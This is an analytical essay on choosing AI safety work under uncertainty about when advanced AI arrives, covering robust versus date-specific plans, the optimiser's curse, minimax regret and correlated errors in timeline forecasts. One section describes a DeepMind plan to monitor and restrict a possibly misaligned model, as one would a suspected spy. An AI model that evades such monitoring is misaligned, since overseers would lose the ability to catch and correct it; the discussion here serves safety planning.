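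Broad headings that belong on everyone's list, such as "basic safety research", can also hide large differences in what people would do. If AI were five years away, a safety researcher who commented on the post would probably scale up the best existing methods, "warts and all". With ten years, they would look for conceptual progress that others could scale up later. With 20, they would concentrate on building the field, for example by clarifying the problems and mentoring people. They guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would also find better timeline estimates useful for choosing technical projects.

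The same researcher was confident that AI arriving within ten years would come from deep learning, the method behind current systems. If AI were to arrive later, the researcher would do more theory and take chances on neglected kinds of machine learning. So even within technical safety, the choices tailored to AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045 seem quite different from one another.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

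Google DeepMind has built uncertainty about timelines into its safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain when AI will at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which the company could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. This requires safeguards that fit easily into how companies train and run models today.

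The approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the right goals, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge whether another system's actions are good. The second, in case the first fails, is to monitor what the model does and restrict what it can reach, as an employer would with an employee who might be a spy.

If AI arrived in 2027, this work would be about as useful as any other work not designed only for 2027. Someone planning only for that date would probably drop the longer-range research on overseeing systems far more capable than people, and spend the time fitting monitors to the particular agents that one company was about to release. The two plans overlap so much that the anytime approach might be only slightly less useful if AI arrived then.

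The plan from Shah and colleagues could lose much more of its value if AI arrives late. It leaves out foundational research, which they acknowledge could take many years but might bring greater safety benefits. It also assumes that AI companies will keep using the current paradigm of learning and search driven by growing amounts of computing power and data. If progress within that paradigm stalls, the plan becomes less relevant, but the danger also recedes. If a different paradigm replaces it, they say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. A stall followed by a new paradigm is one of the more natural ways for AI to arrive as late as 2045, so the plan's safeguards could be weakest if AI arrives that late.

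DeepMind expects to cope with a late arrival by changing its plan, and doesn't expect today's safeguards to last that long, so "anytime" doesn't mean "on any date". Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the plan, said in *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025) that the team uses moderate planning horizons and will very probably replan within them. In an interview excerpt quoted in *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah puts the usual horizon at between three months and five years.

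Albanie also told Filan that the team's portfolio includes some options that wouldn't make much sense if AI progress accelerated sharply. DeepMind therefore combines a core of work aimed at early AI, which it hopes will also help if AI arrives later, with a few specialised choices for slower progress. Nobody at the company has published an estimate of how much less the core would help, for any given arrival date, than work aimed at that date.

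### Investments meant to hold their value

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, list a different set of robust choices in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). (Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a new paradigm, because none of them depends on a particular technical design.

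They contrast these investments with policies that suit only some timelines. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI will come soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if there will be time to respond.

The distinction between a capacity and its products matters in evaluation. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with around 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and the test soon stopped distinguishing the best models. The RAND researchers say leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. People will therefore learn almost nothing in 2035 from a test written for 2027, but an institute that knows how to write new tests could still be useful.

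Shah argues for outside evaluators. He told Wiblin that good judgements about AI safety require detailed knowledge, which specialist organisations can build up and apply as the facts change. An evaluator therefore stays useful for longer than a written commitment to a fixed practice, such as the old advice on pretraining data. Shah was less sure that giving evaluators access to companies was politically achievable.

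The table compares these candidates for early and late AI arrival dates. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and nobody has measured the differences between the robust and specialised options.

| Candidate | If AI arrives in 2027 | If AI arrives in 2045 | What a specialist would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime safeguards | Companies can apply them to the models they have | They help if AI still comes from the current paradigm | For 2027, fit safeguards to one company's agents; for 2045, do foundational research |
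| Evaluation institutes | Existing institutes can test the next models; new ones may be too late | Staff and methods remain useful, but today's tests don't | For 2027, test only the leading companies' systems; for 2045, train future evaluators |
| Tracking AI progress | It helps if warnings come often and someone can act on them within weeks | A long record could improve forecasts and planning | For 2027, track automated research inside companies; for 2045, develop forecasting methods |
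| Government expertise | Only people already in post, or nearly so, can help | Officials have time to gain experience and influence | For 2027, brief current officials; for 2045, support students and junior staff |
| International forums | An emergency contact channel might be ready | Long cooperation could lead to binding agreements | For 2027, set up that channel; for 2045, build safety communities in several countries |

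The RAND researchers warn that on the shortest credible timelines, many of their proposed investments would not mature in time to be useful. They also say annual assessments would be too slow for tracking progress if transformative abilities appeared in the late 2020s. They still defend the value of the investments "as a portfolio" and advise decision-makers to begin at once with whatever they can do quickly.

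Much of the list therefore looks like work for middle and late dates that transfers well between them, while the anytime approach looks like work for early dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the RAND investments achieve 2 units in 2027 and 7 on each later date, while the anytime approach achieves 8, 5 and 2. Their expected values are 5.5 and 5. Both beat the original bet on 2035, at 4.6, but fall short of the example's robust choice, at 6. Perhaps few real projects achieve 6 on every date, which would support Ma's doubt that robust plans exist in AI governance. An evaluation institute that already has staff and access to companies is probably the best counterexample among these candidates, because it avoids the start-up delay and can replace its tests as they stop being useful.

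### What a measurement would need

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives one of the few calculations of how much is lost by using a robust rule. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during the last stage of AI development, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. Gan compares the results with those of the best fixed shares for someone who already knew. Among the rules tested, fixing the shares in advance gives only slightly worse results unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

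This is encouraging for robust rules in general, but the model's uncertainty is about the technology of safety research, not the date when AI arrives. The results also come from assumptions about risk, not from data. The central difficulty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the earlier paper on which this one builds, is that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much good the entries in the table above represent.

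Researchers could more easily study past work by listing safety projects from 2016 and 2021, noting which dates each one was meant for, and asking independent judges how much it helps with the systems of 2026. Dafoe's new field would presumably score well and the advice on pretraining data badly, but Ord and Shah chose those examples to make a point. A fair sample would also include abandoned projects that nobody now mentions, which are the hardest to find.

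## Does doubt about the models favour hedging?

Titotal criticised a forecasting model in detail and advised making plans robust. Ma rejected that advice. Although a bet on one date is only as good as the forecast behind it, doubt about the model can lower the bet's expected value, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the planner is unsure about.

### Averaging over models

Suppose a planner has two forecasting models and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The early model puts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. The late model puts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the same dates. With the payoffs from the three-date example, the expected values are:

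| Choice | Early model | Late model | Equal average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 4.15 |
| Specialised for 2035 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 4.15 |
| Equal split among the three | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timeline-robust | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who fully trusted the early model would bet on 2027, and someone who fully trusted the late model would bet on 2045. Both would expect 6.4 units and turn down the robust choice. A planner who gives the models equal weight should take the robust choice, because the averaged probabilities are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and no bet has an expected value above 4.15 units. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

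Putting half the money on 2027 and half on 2045, to do well under both models, is worth 4.15, the same as either bet alone. The equal split is worth only 4. With constant returns, a split still can't be worth more than the best bet in it, so averaging over models can support a robust choice but not a split.

In this example, the planner would have to be very sure of the early model before betting on 2027. If *q* is the probability that the early model is right, the bet is worth 1.9 + 4.5*q*, which exceeds the robust choice's value of 6 only when *q* is above 91%. If the robust choice were worth 4, the threshold would be 47%, and a planner who put *q* at 50% should bet.

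For any number of models, with probability *q*<sub>m</sub> on model *m*, the calculation is

$$\sum_m q_m \sum_w p_m(w)\,V(a,w) = \sum_w \bar p(w)\,V(a,w), \quad \text{where } \bar p(w) = \sum_m q_m\,p_m(w)$$

Averaging several forecasts, as Ord suggests, gives a planner a broad timeline that already includes all the doubt about which forecast is right. A planner who then leans further towards robust work because "the models might be wrong" counts that doubt twice, unless the concern is an error that all the forecasters share, which averaging can't remove.

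Some disagreements between models don't change the value of a bet. If one model assigns the three dates probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the bet on 2035 is worth 6.4 under both models and under their average.

Doubt about leverage can even favour betting over hedging. Suppose the probabilities are the original 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the planner gives a 10% chance to a theory on which the bet on 2027 would do 100 units of good, instead of 10, if AI arrived then. The bet's average payoff if AI arrives in 2027 is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and its overall value is 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.4. The bet is now worth more than the robust choice, even though the planner thinks the theory is probably false.

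Some people take this as a reason not to average. In the discussion of an EA Forum post, *The best cause will disappoint you*, one commenter defends "cluster thinking" by quoting Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. A cluster thinker asks what each perspective recommends and weighs the recommendations, so a shaky theory gets no extra influence from an extreme conclusion. Karnofsky's evidence is that successful prediction systems combine many models. Another commenter replies that those systems average predictions, not decisions, and that the extreme model will still dominate if you average models and then maximise expected value. The reply seems correct, and it leaves cluster thinking with little evidence, but it doesn't show that the planner should believe the figure of 100.

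### The optimiser's curse

People who pick the option with the highest estimated value will usually find that it does less good than they expected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased (right on average). An option can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, and picking the top option selects for both.

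Suppose three specialised choices are each worth 4.5 units, and a funder's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, with independent errors. At least one estimate will be too high seven times out of eight, so the highest estimate averages 7/8 × 6.5 + 1/8 × 2.5 = 6, although the choice is worth 4.5. If the funder also has a robust choice that they know to be worth 6, then seven times out of eight they will pick a specialised choice that appears to be worth 6.5 and get 1.5 units less than the robust choice would have given them.

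The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is really best, and write *v* for true values and *v̂* for estimates. Then

$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because *b*'s true value is at least as high as *a*'s, and the second because *a* has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen option can't be negative.

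The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. Smith and Winkler found that when the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-rated of three options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised their original figures for this case after correcting a mistake in the simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values lie two standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.21 and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

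So the curse is mild for someone choosing between projects that differ tenfold, as in Ord's example, if the difference is real. One commenter on the EA Forum post makes this point about charitable causes in general. But the evidence for a tenfold difference is usually another estimate, and MacAskill and Taylor say their own estimates could easily have come out in a different order on another day.

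The optimiser's curse is weaker when errors push all the estimates the same way, because they don't favour any one option, and stronger when errors push estimates in opposite directions. Errors in valuing bets on different dates probably push in opposite directions, since the probabilities of the dates have to add up to one. A planner who gives 2027 too much probability must give other dates too little, and so overestimates the bet on 2027 and underestimates bets on the other dates.

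### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the planner would expect of such an option before studying it. When both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \alpha \times \text{estimate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{prior}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_V/\sigma_\mu)^2}$$

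Here *σ*<sub>V</sub> is the standard deviation of the errors and *σ*<sub>μ</sub> that of the true values. The noisier the estimate, the closer the adjusted value is to the prior.

Suppose safety projects are worth 4 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A funder estimates that a bet on 2027 is worth 8, with an error of 4, and a robust choice is worth 6, with an error of 1.

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
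|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 2027 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Timeline-robust | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The robust choice is now ahead, and the bet would need an estimate above 12 to overtake it. But if both estimates had an error of 2, each would get a weight of 0.5, and the adjusted values would be 6 for the bet and 5 for the robust choice. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion towards the same prior makes the funder more modest about all the options but doesn't change their order.

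*The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a choice between two groups of charitable projects that are equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative group are four times as large. Someone who always picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring that group. GiveWell makes a rough adjustment for such errors when it multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence might not hold up if researchers repeated the work.

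Whether shrinkage favours robust work therefore depends on which estimates are noisier. There is one good reason to think the estimates for specialised work are. An error about the date has no effect on a choice that achieves 6 on every date, whereas the bet on 2035 loses 0.9 units for every ten percentage points by which the planner overestimates the chance of 2035.

But the 6 is also an estimate, and perhaps a poor one. It is probably easier to judge how much a monitoring tool will help with one company's current agents than how much government expertise will help over 20 years. Greenblatt's point that near dates are more concrete supports the bettor here. A funder who shrinks the estimates honestly might prefer well-understood work for 2027 to robust institutions whose benefits nobody can trace.

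The curse gives no reason to split the money, either. If returns are constant, the option with the highest value after the funder adjusts the estimates is still the best use of all the money. A commenter from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, described the curse as one of many reasons for the appeal of "worldview diversification", which means dividing a budget among different views of what matters most. The case for diversification must rest mostly on the other reasons, such as diminishing returns.

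### Equal shares in the stock market

The best-known evidence that people can do well by ignoring their estimates comes from finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of splitting the money equally among all the assets. Most of the methods are designed to find the best trade-off between expected return and volatility, and several correct for errors in the estimates.

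The researchers used seven datasets of monthly returns, including those of American industries and the stock markets of several countries. For each month, they chose a portfolio using only data from earlier months and recorded how it performed. They judged the results by return per unit of volatility, by the safe return that a cautious investor would accept instead, and by how much trading each method required. None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures.

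An earlier version of the study, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), explains why. Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 8% and volatility of 20%, and their returns are almost perfectly correlated. The right portfolio is half of each. But if an investor estimates one expected return at 9% instead of 8%, following the standard formula means putting 635% of their wealth into that asset and betting 535% against the other. For realistic American data, the researchers calculated that an investor with 25 assets would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data before the standard method could be expected to beat equal shares. Investors usually use five or ten years of data.

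The finding has held up fairly well. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the tests with data up to 2023. More methods than in the original study beat equal shares on particular datasets, but none did so on every dataset and measure.

The investment results don't show that a safety funder should split its money equally between 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two of the three measures reward low volatility, which would count in favour of a split even if it had a lower expected return. A funder who maximises expected value has no preference for low volatility. Investors can also borrow and bet against assets, so a small error can produce an absurd portfolio, whereas a funder can at worst put all its money into the wrong timeline. An equal split also depends on which dates the funder lists. A funder who lists 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2045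 would give three-quarters of the money to work for this decade.

DeMiguel and colleagues use equal shares as a benchmark and don't recommend them. They expect optimisation to do better when there is plenty of data, when the best portfolio is much better than equal shares, and when there are few assets. Planners in AI safety have almost no data, which favours equal shares, but they may have only a few dates to consider and large differences in leverage between them, which would favour optimising.

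The lesson applies best to a whole field with diminishing returns. In the earlier example of 100 workers, leverage was twice as high for 2027, so the field did best by assigning 46, 31 and 23 workers to the three dates. That split did about 0.08 units better than equal thirds. If the field wrongly believes that leverage is twice as high for 2045, it will assign 23, 31 and 46 workers and do about 0.21 units worse than equal thirds. Between these two possibilities, optimising beats equal thirds only if the field is right at least roughly three times out of four. Both differences are small compared with what the field would lose by making a concentrated bet.

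### Choosing without probabilities

Averaging and shrinking both require the planner to assign probabilities, including to the models themselves. Some people doubt that anyone can do this for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record in forecasting AGI, because it hasn't happened, and that skill at short-term questions may not carry over. It cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones or from predictions that had already failed. It gives its lowest robustness rating to predictions of specific dates and to economic forecasts, and its highest to trends in computing power.

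Economists call this situation "ambiguity". In *Choosing Treatment Policies Under Ambiguity*, Manski (2011) defines a planner as facing ambiguity when they know only part of what they need and don't feel able to put a subjective probability distribution on the rest.

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule, called minimax regret, that needs no probabilities. A choice's regret in a given world is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best choice for that world would have achieved. The rule is to take the choice whose largest regret across all worlds is smallest. In the three-date example, it gives the following results.

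| Choice | Regret in 2027 | Regret in 2035 | Regret in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Specialised for 2035 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Equal split among the three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Timeline-robust | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robust choice ranks first on minimax regret, as it did on expected value, but the equal split moves up to second, ahead of every bet. If the robust choice were worth only 3 on each date, its regret would be 7, and the planner should choose the split, even though returns are constant and the bet on 2035 has a higher expected value. Minimax regret therefore gives a reason for splitting that expected value doesn't.

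### Manski's case for diversifying

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying public policy under ambiguity. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he argues that researchers reach firm conclusions by making assumptions they can't defend, partly because scientists and the public reward firm conclusions. When he drops those assumptions, he sometimes finds that we know surprisingly little.

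One of his examples is the Perry Preschool Project, a randomised experiment in which 67% of the children who received preschool finished high school, compared with 49% of those who didn't. If a programme offered preschool without requiring it, the rate could fall outside that range. Some children may do better without preschool, and nobody knows how parents would choose, so the experiment shows only that the rate would lie between 16% and 100%. AI forecasters face a harder problem because they have no randomised experiment to work from.

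Manski explains his remedy with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes untreated. Only one of the two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half the people, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks reasonable people could defend either policy.

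With even odds, giving everyone the same treatment and dividing the community evenly between the two both save half the community on average, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either. If one treatment were 60% likely to work, giving it to everyone would save 60% on average, while an even division would save 50%. The reason to divide would then be distrust of the 60% estimate or a particular aversion to the risk of everyone dying.

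A second wave of infections would strengthen the case for diversifying, because doctors could see which treatment had worked in the first wave and give it to everyone in the second. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. Safety funders can do something similar with methods and teams, since they make grants every year and can see which ones produce good work. They can't do it with dates, because they won't know that a forecast of 2027 was wrong until 2027 has passed.

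The minimax-regret rule can also favour mixing a robust choice with a bet. Suppose a funder knows that the robust choice is worth 6, but knows only that the bet's expected value is between 3 and 8. If the funder puts a share *x* into the bet, the regret is 2(1 − *x*) if the bet is worth 8 and 3*x* if it is worth 3. The maximum regret is lowest at *x* = 0.4, where it is 1.2, compared with 2 if everything goes into the robust choice and 3 if everything goes into the bet.

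In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) says the rule always divides people between an existing policy and a new one when it is unclear which is better, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. Safety projects don't raise the moral objection, but they can have large fixed costs. If a project needs a 60% share to get started, for example, a 40% share is no use.

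### Objections to minimax regret

The rule ignores how likely each world is. If AI had a 90% chance of arriving in 2035, the bet on that date would be worth 9.1 and the robust choice 6, but the table of regrets would be the same and the planner would still take the robust choice. Using the rule also still requires judging probabilities, since somebody has to decide which dates go in the table. Suppose a funder adds 2100, and that if AI arrived then, the robust choice would achieve nothing, each existing bet would achieve 1 and some new choice would achieve 10. The robust choice would then have the largest regret in the table, at 10, however unlikely 2100 may be.

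A planner can partly answer this objection by comparing regret across forecasting models instead of dates. Under both the early and the late model, the best bet is worth 6.4. The robust choice has a regret of 0.4 whichever model is right, compared with 2.4 for the equal split and up to 4.5 for the bets on 2027 and 2045. This method takes into account the probabilities within each model, but it still gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a good one.

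Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the ranking. One example is a crash programme that would achieve 20 units if AI arrived in 2027 but do 5 units of harm if it arrived on either later date.

| Choice | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 9 | 10 |
| Specialised for 2035 | 9 | 19 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 9 | 19 |
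| Equal split among the three | 6 | 16 |
| Timeline-robust | 4 | 14 |
| Crash programme | – | 15 |

The planner rejects the crash programme, but its presence on the list makes the planner switch from the robust choice to the bet on 2027, even though neither of those choices would achieve anything different. A defender could say that the list should matter because missed opportunities matter. But anyone with enough imagination can think of another emergency measure that would look brilliant if AI arrived next year, and it seems wrong for a funder's decision to depend on whether someone has. This objection looks strong enough to rule out minimax regret as the only test, though the table of regrets is still useful for seeing where a plan is vulnerable.

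### Testing a plan before weighing the odds

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed an approach called robust decision making, which leaves probabilities until the end. Analysts test a candidate plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to protect against them, and test it again. Then they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better.

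The method would quickly show that the bet on 2035 fails if AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. The planner might then repair the bet, for example by training staff who could move to urgent work at short notice. If the repairs lowered the payoff in 2035 from 10 to 9 and raised the payoff on the other dates from 1 to 5, the plan would be worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, more than the original robust choice. The chance of finding an option like this is probably the best reason to use the method, and the planner can pursue it without giving up on expected value.

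The weak point is that the result depends on what counts as failure. The robust choice achieves 6 units on all three dates, so it always passes if the minimum is 5 but always fails if the minimum is 7, while each bet would still pass on one date. Analysts also have to choose which assumptions to vary, and a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* warns that a plan can pass every pessimistic scenario in a model and still fail because of something the model left out. In this example, the steady payoff shows only that the choice is robust to the date.

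It is often easier to ask how likely failure would have to be to change the decision than to forecast how likely it is. A planner who distrusts every published timeline may still be confident that no date should be given a probability as high as 56%, the threshold for a bet to beat a robust choice worth 6. If the robust choice is worth only 4, the threshold falls to a third, and it is much harder to be confident that no date should be given that much.

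## What if timeline forecasts are wrong together?

Averaging several forecasts cancels out mistakes that only one forecaster made, but it can't remove a mistake they all made. AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake, because they watch the same measurements, borrow from one another's models and often know one another. A planner who sees 20 forecasts clustered around one year may have much less evidence for that year than 20 independent forecasts would provide.

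### Why 20 forecasts can be worth fewer than two

Suppose *n* forecasters each miss the true date by some error, all the errors have the same standard deviation *σ*, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *c*. If *c* is 0, learning that one forecaster was too early tells you nothing about the others. If *c* is 1, they all miss by the same amount. The error in their average forecast has a variance of

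$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}$$

With *m* independent forecasters, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

If the errors of 20 forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent forecasts. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of eight years, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 6.3 years, compared with 1.8 years if the forecasts were independent.

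| Number of forecasters | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/*c*, where *c* is the correlation between forecasters, so at a correlation of 0.6 a million forecasters count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones. Adding a few people who work from different evidence helps far more than adding people who work from the same evidence.

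Close agreement between forecasts can be a warning sign, because an error they all share moves them together and doesn't widen their spread. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of *σ* and the errors have a correlation of *c*, the forecasts spread around their own average with a standard deviation of about *σ*√(1 − *c*). When *σ* is eight years, that spread is about eight years if *c* is 0, five if it is 0.6 and only two and a half if it is 0.9.

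The formula is about errors, but forecasts can also agree for good reasons. Twenty people who read the same accurate thermometer will all report the same correct temperature. Nobody can measure *c* for AI timelines until the dates of enough milestones are known, so the 0.6 is only an illustration. It is still possible to look at what the forecasters have in common.

### How much rests on METR's measurements

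Many forecasters rely on the same series of measurements from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for moving its dates earlier in April 2026. Its forecasters had switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon series, added METR's results for newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The fourth reason came from Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, but he expressed it in METR's units. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. AI Futures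 Project acknowledged flaws in the series but still called it the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when coding will be automated. The group also had other evidence, such as the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding tool.

In March, METR (2026) corrected the series by removing a term from its statistical model that had made the curves relating success to task length too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and a different selection could double or halve a result. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR considered would lower recent 50% horizons, so people who relied on the published figures may all have erred in the same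 direction.

If every measurement is off by the same proportion, the forecast date changes little. When the horizon doubles every four months, cutting every measurement by 20% delays any given milestone by about 1.3 months, and halving every measurement delays it by four. An error in the doubling time matters much more. Going from a horizon of one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at four months per doubling and about 60 at five and a half. The mistake METR corrected also affected the trend slightly, because it had inflated results for the most capable models and tended to lower them for the weakest.

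The series is also least reliable at the long horizons that matter most to forecasters. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Forecasters have to extend the trend well beyond that to estimate when horizons will reach months or years. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

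Other forecasts use the same material. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the year's progress partly by METR's doubling times. A METR researcher published a simplified version of AI Futures Project's timelines model (METR, 2026). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as small and biased, and worries that experts can easily accept flawed research when it supports a story they already believe. That worry is fair, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong. If the trend is misleading, though, several well-known forecasts are probably misleading in the same way.

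### Borrowed opinions

AI Futures Project knew it depended too much on the time horizon. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to predict when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident.

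Some extra confidence seems reasonable, since revenue has nothing to do with METR's tasks. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may still have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. They also borrowed from one another. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up from AI was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. This probably made his forecast more accurate, but it also means that an error by Greenblatt can affect both their forecasts.

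Greenblatt tries to limit this problem. In his reply to Ord, he said he usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anyone. He does this to avoid "deference cascades", in which one forecaster moves towards a second, who then treats the first one's new number as confirmation. He admits that he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, since he formed it by talking to many of them.

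It would be hard for anyone in this field to forecast timelines independently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who fear extreme risks from AI as "a small world", and says METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. People can also share a reason to sound urgent. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

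### The revisions of November 2026

In November, many forecasters changed their timeline forecasts after reading the same report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was progressing there at roughly twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of AI Futures Project's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A company that had reached this point would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029, and his version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that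 large by November. They named METR's report as the biggest single source of the change.

METR's researchers said they wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From METR's estimate and that guess, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning gives about 1.24. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so the low end of METR's range would hardly have surprised him.

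Outsiders can't easily narrow the range of timelines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so anyone who relies on their conclusion has to trust their reading of that evidence.

Lifland and colleagues supported the new dates with six methods, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But most of these methods start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own automation, or workers' reports of how much AI helps them, so their errors may be correlated. If the errors in any two of the methods have a correlation of 0.8, all six together provide as much information as 1.2 independent methods.

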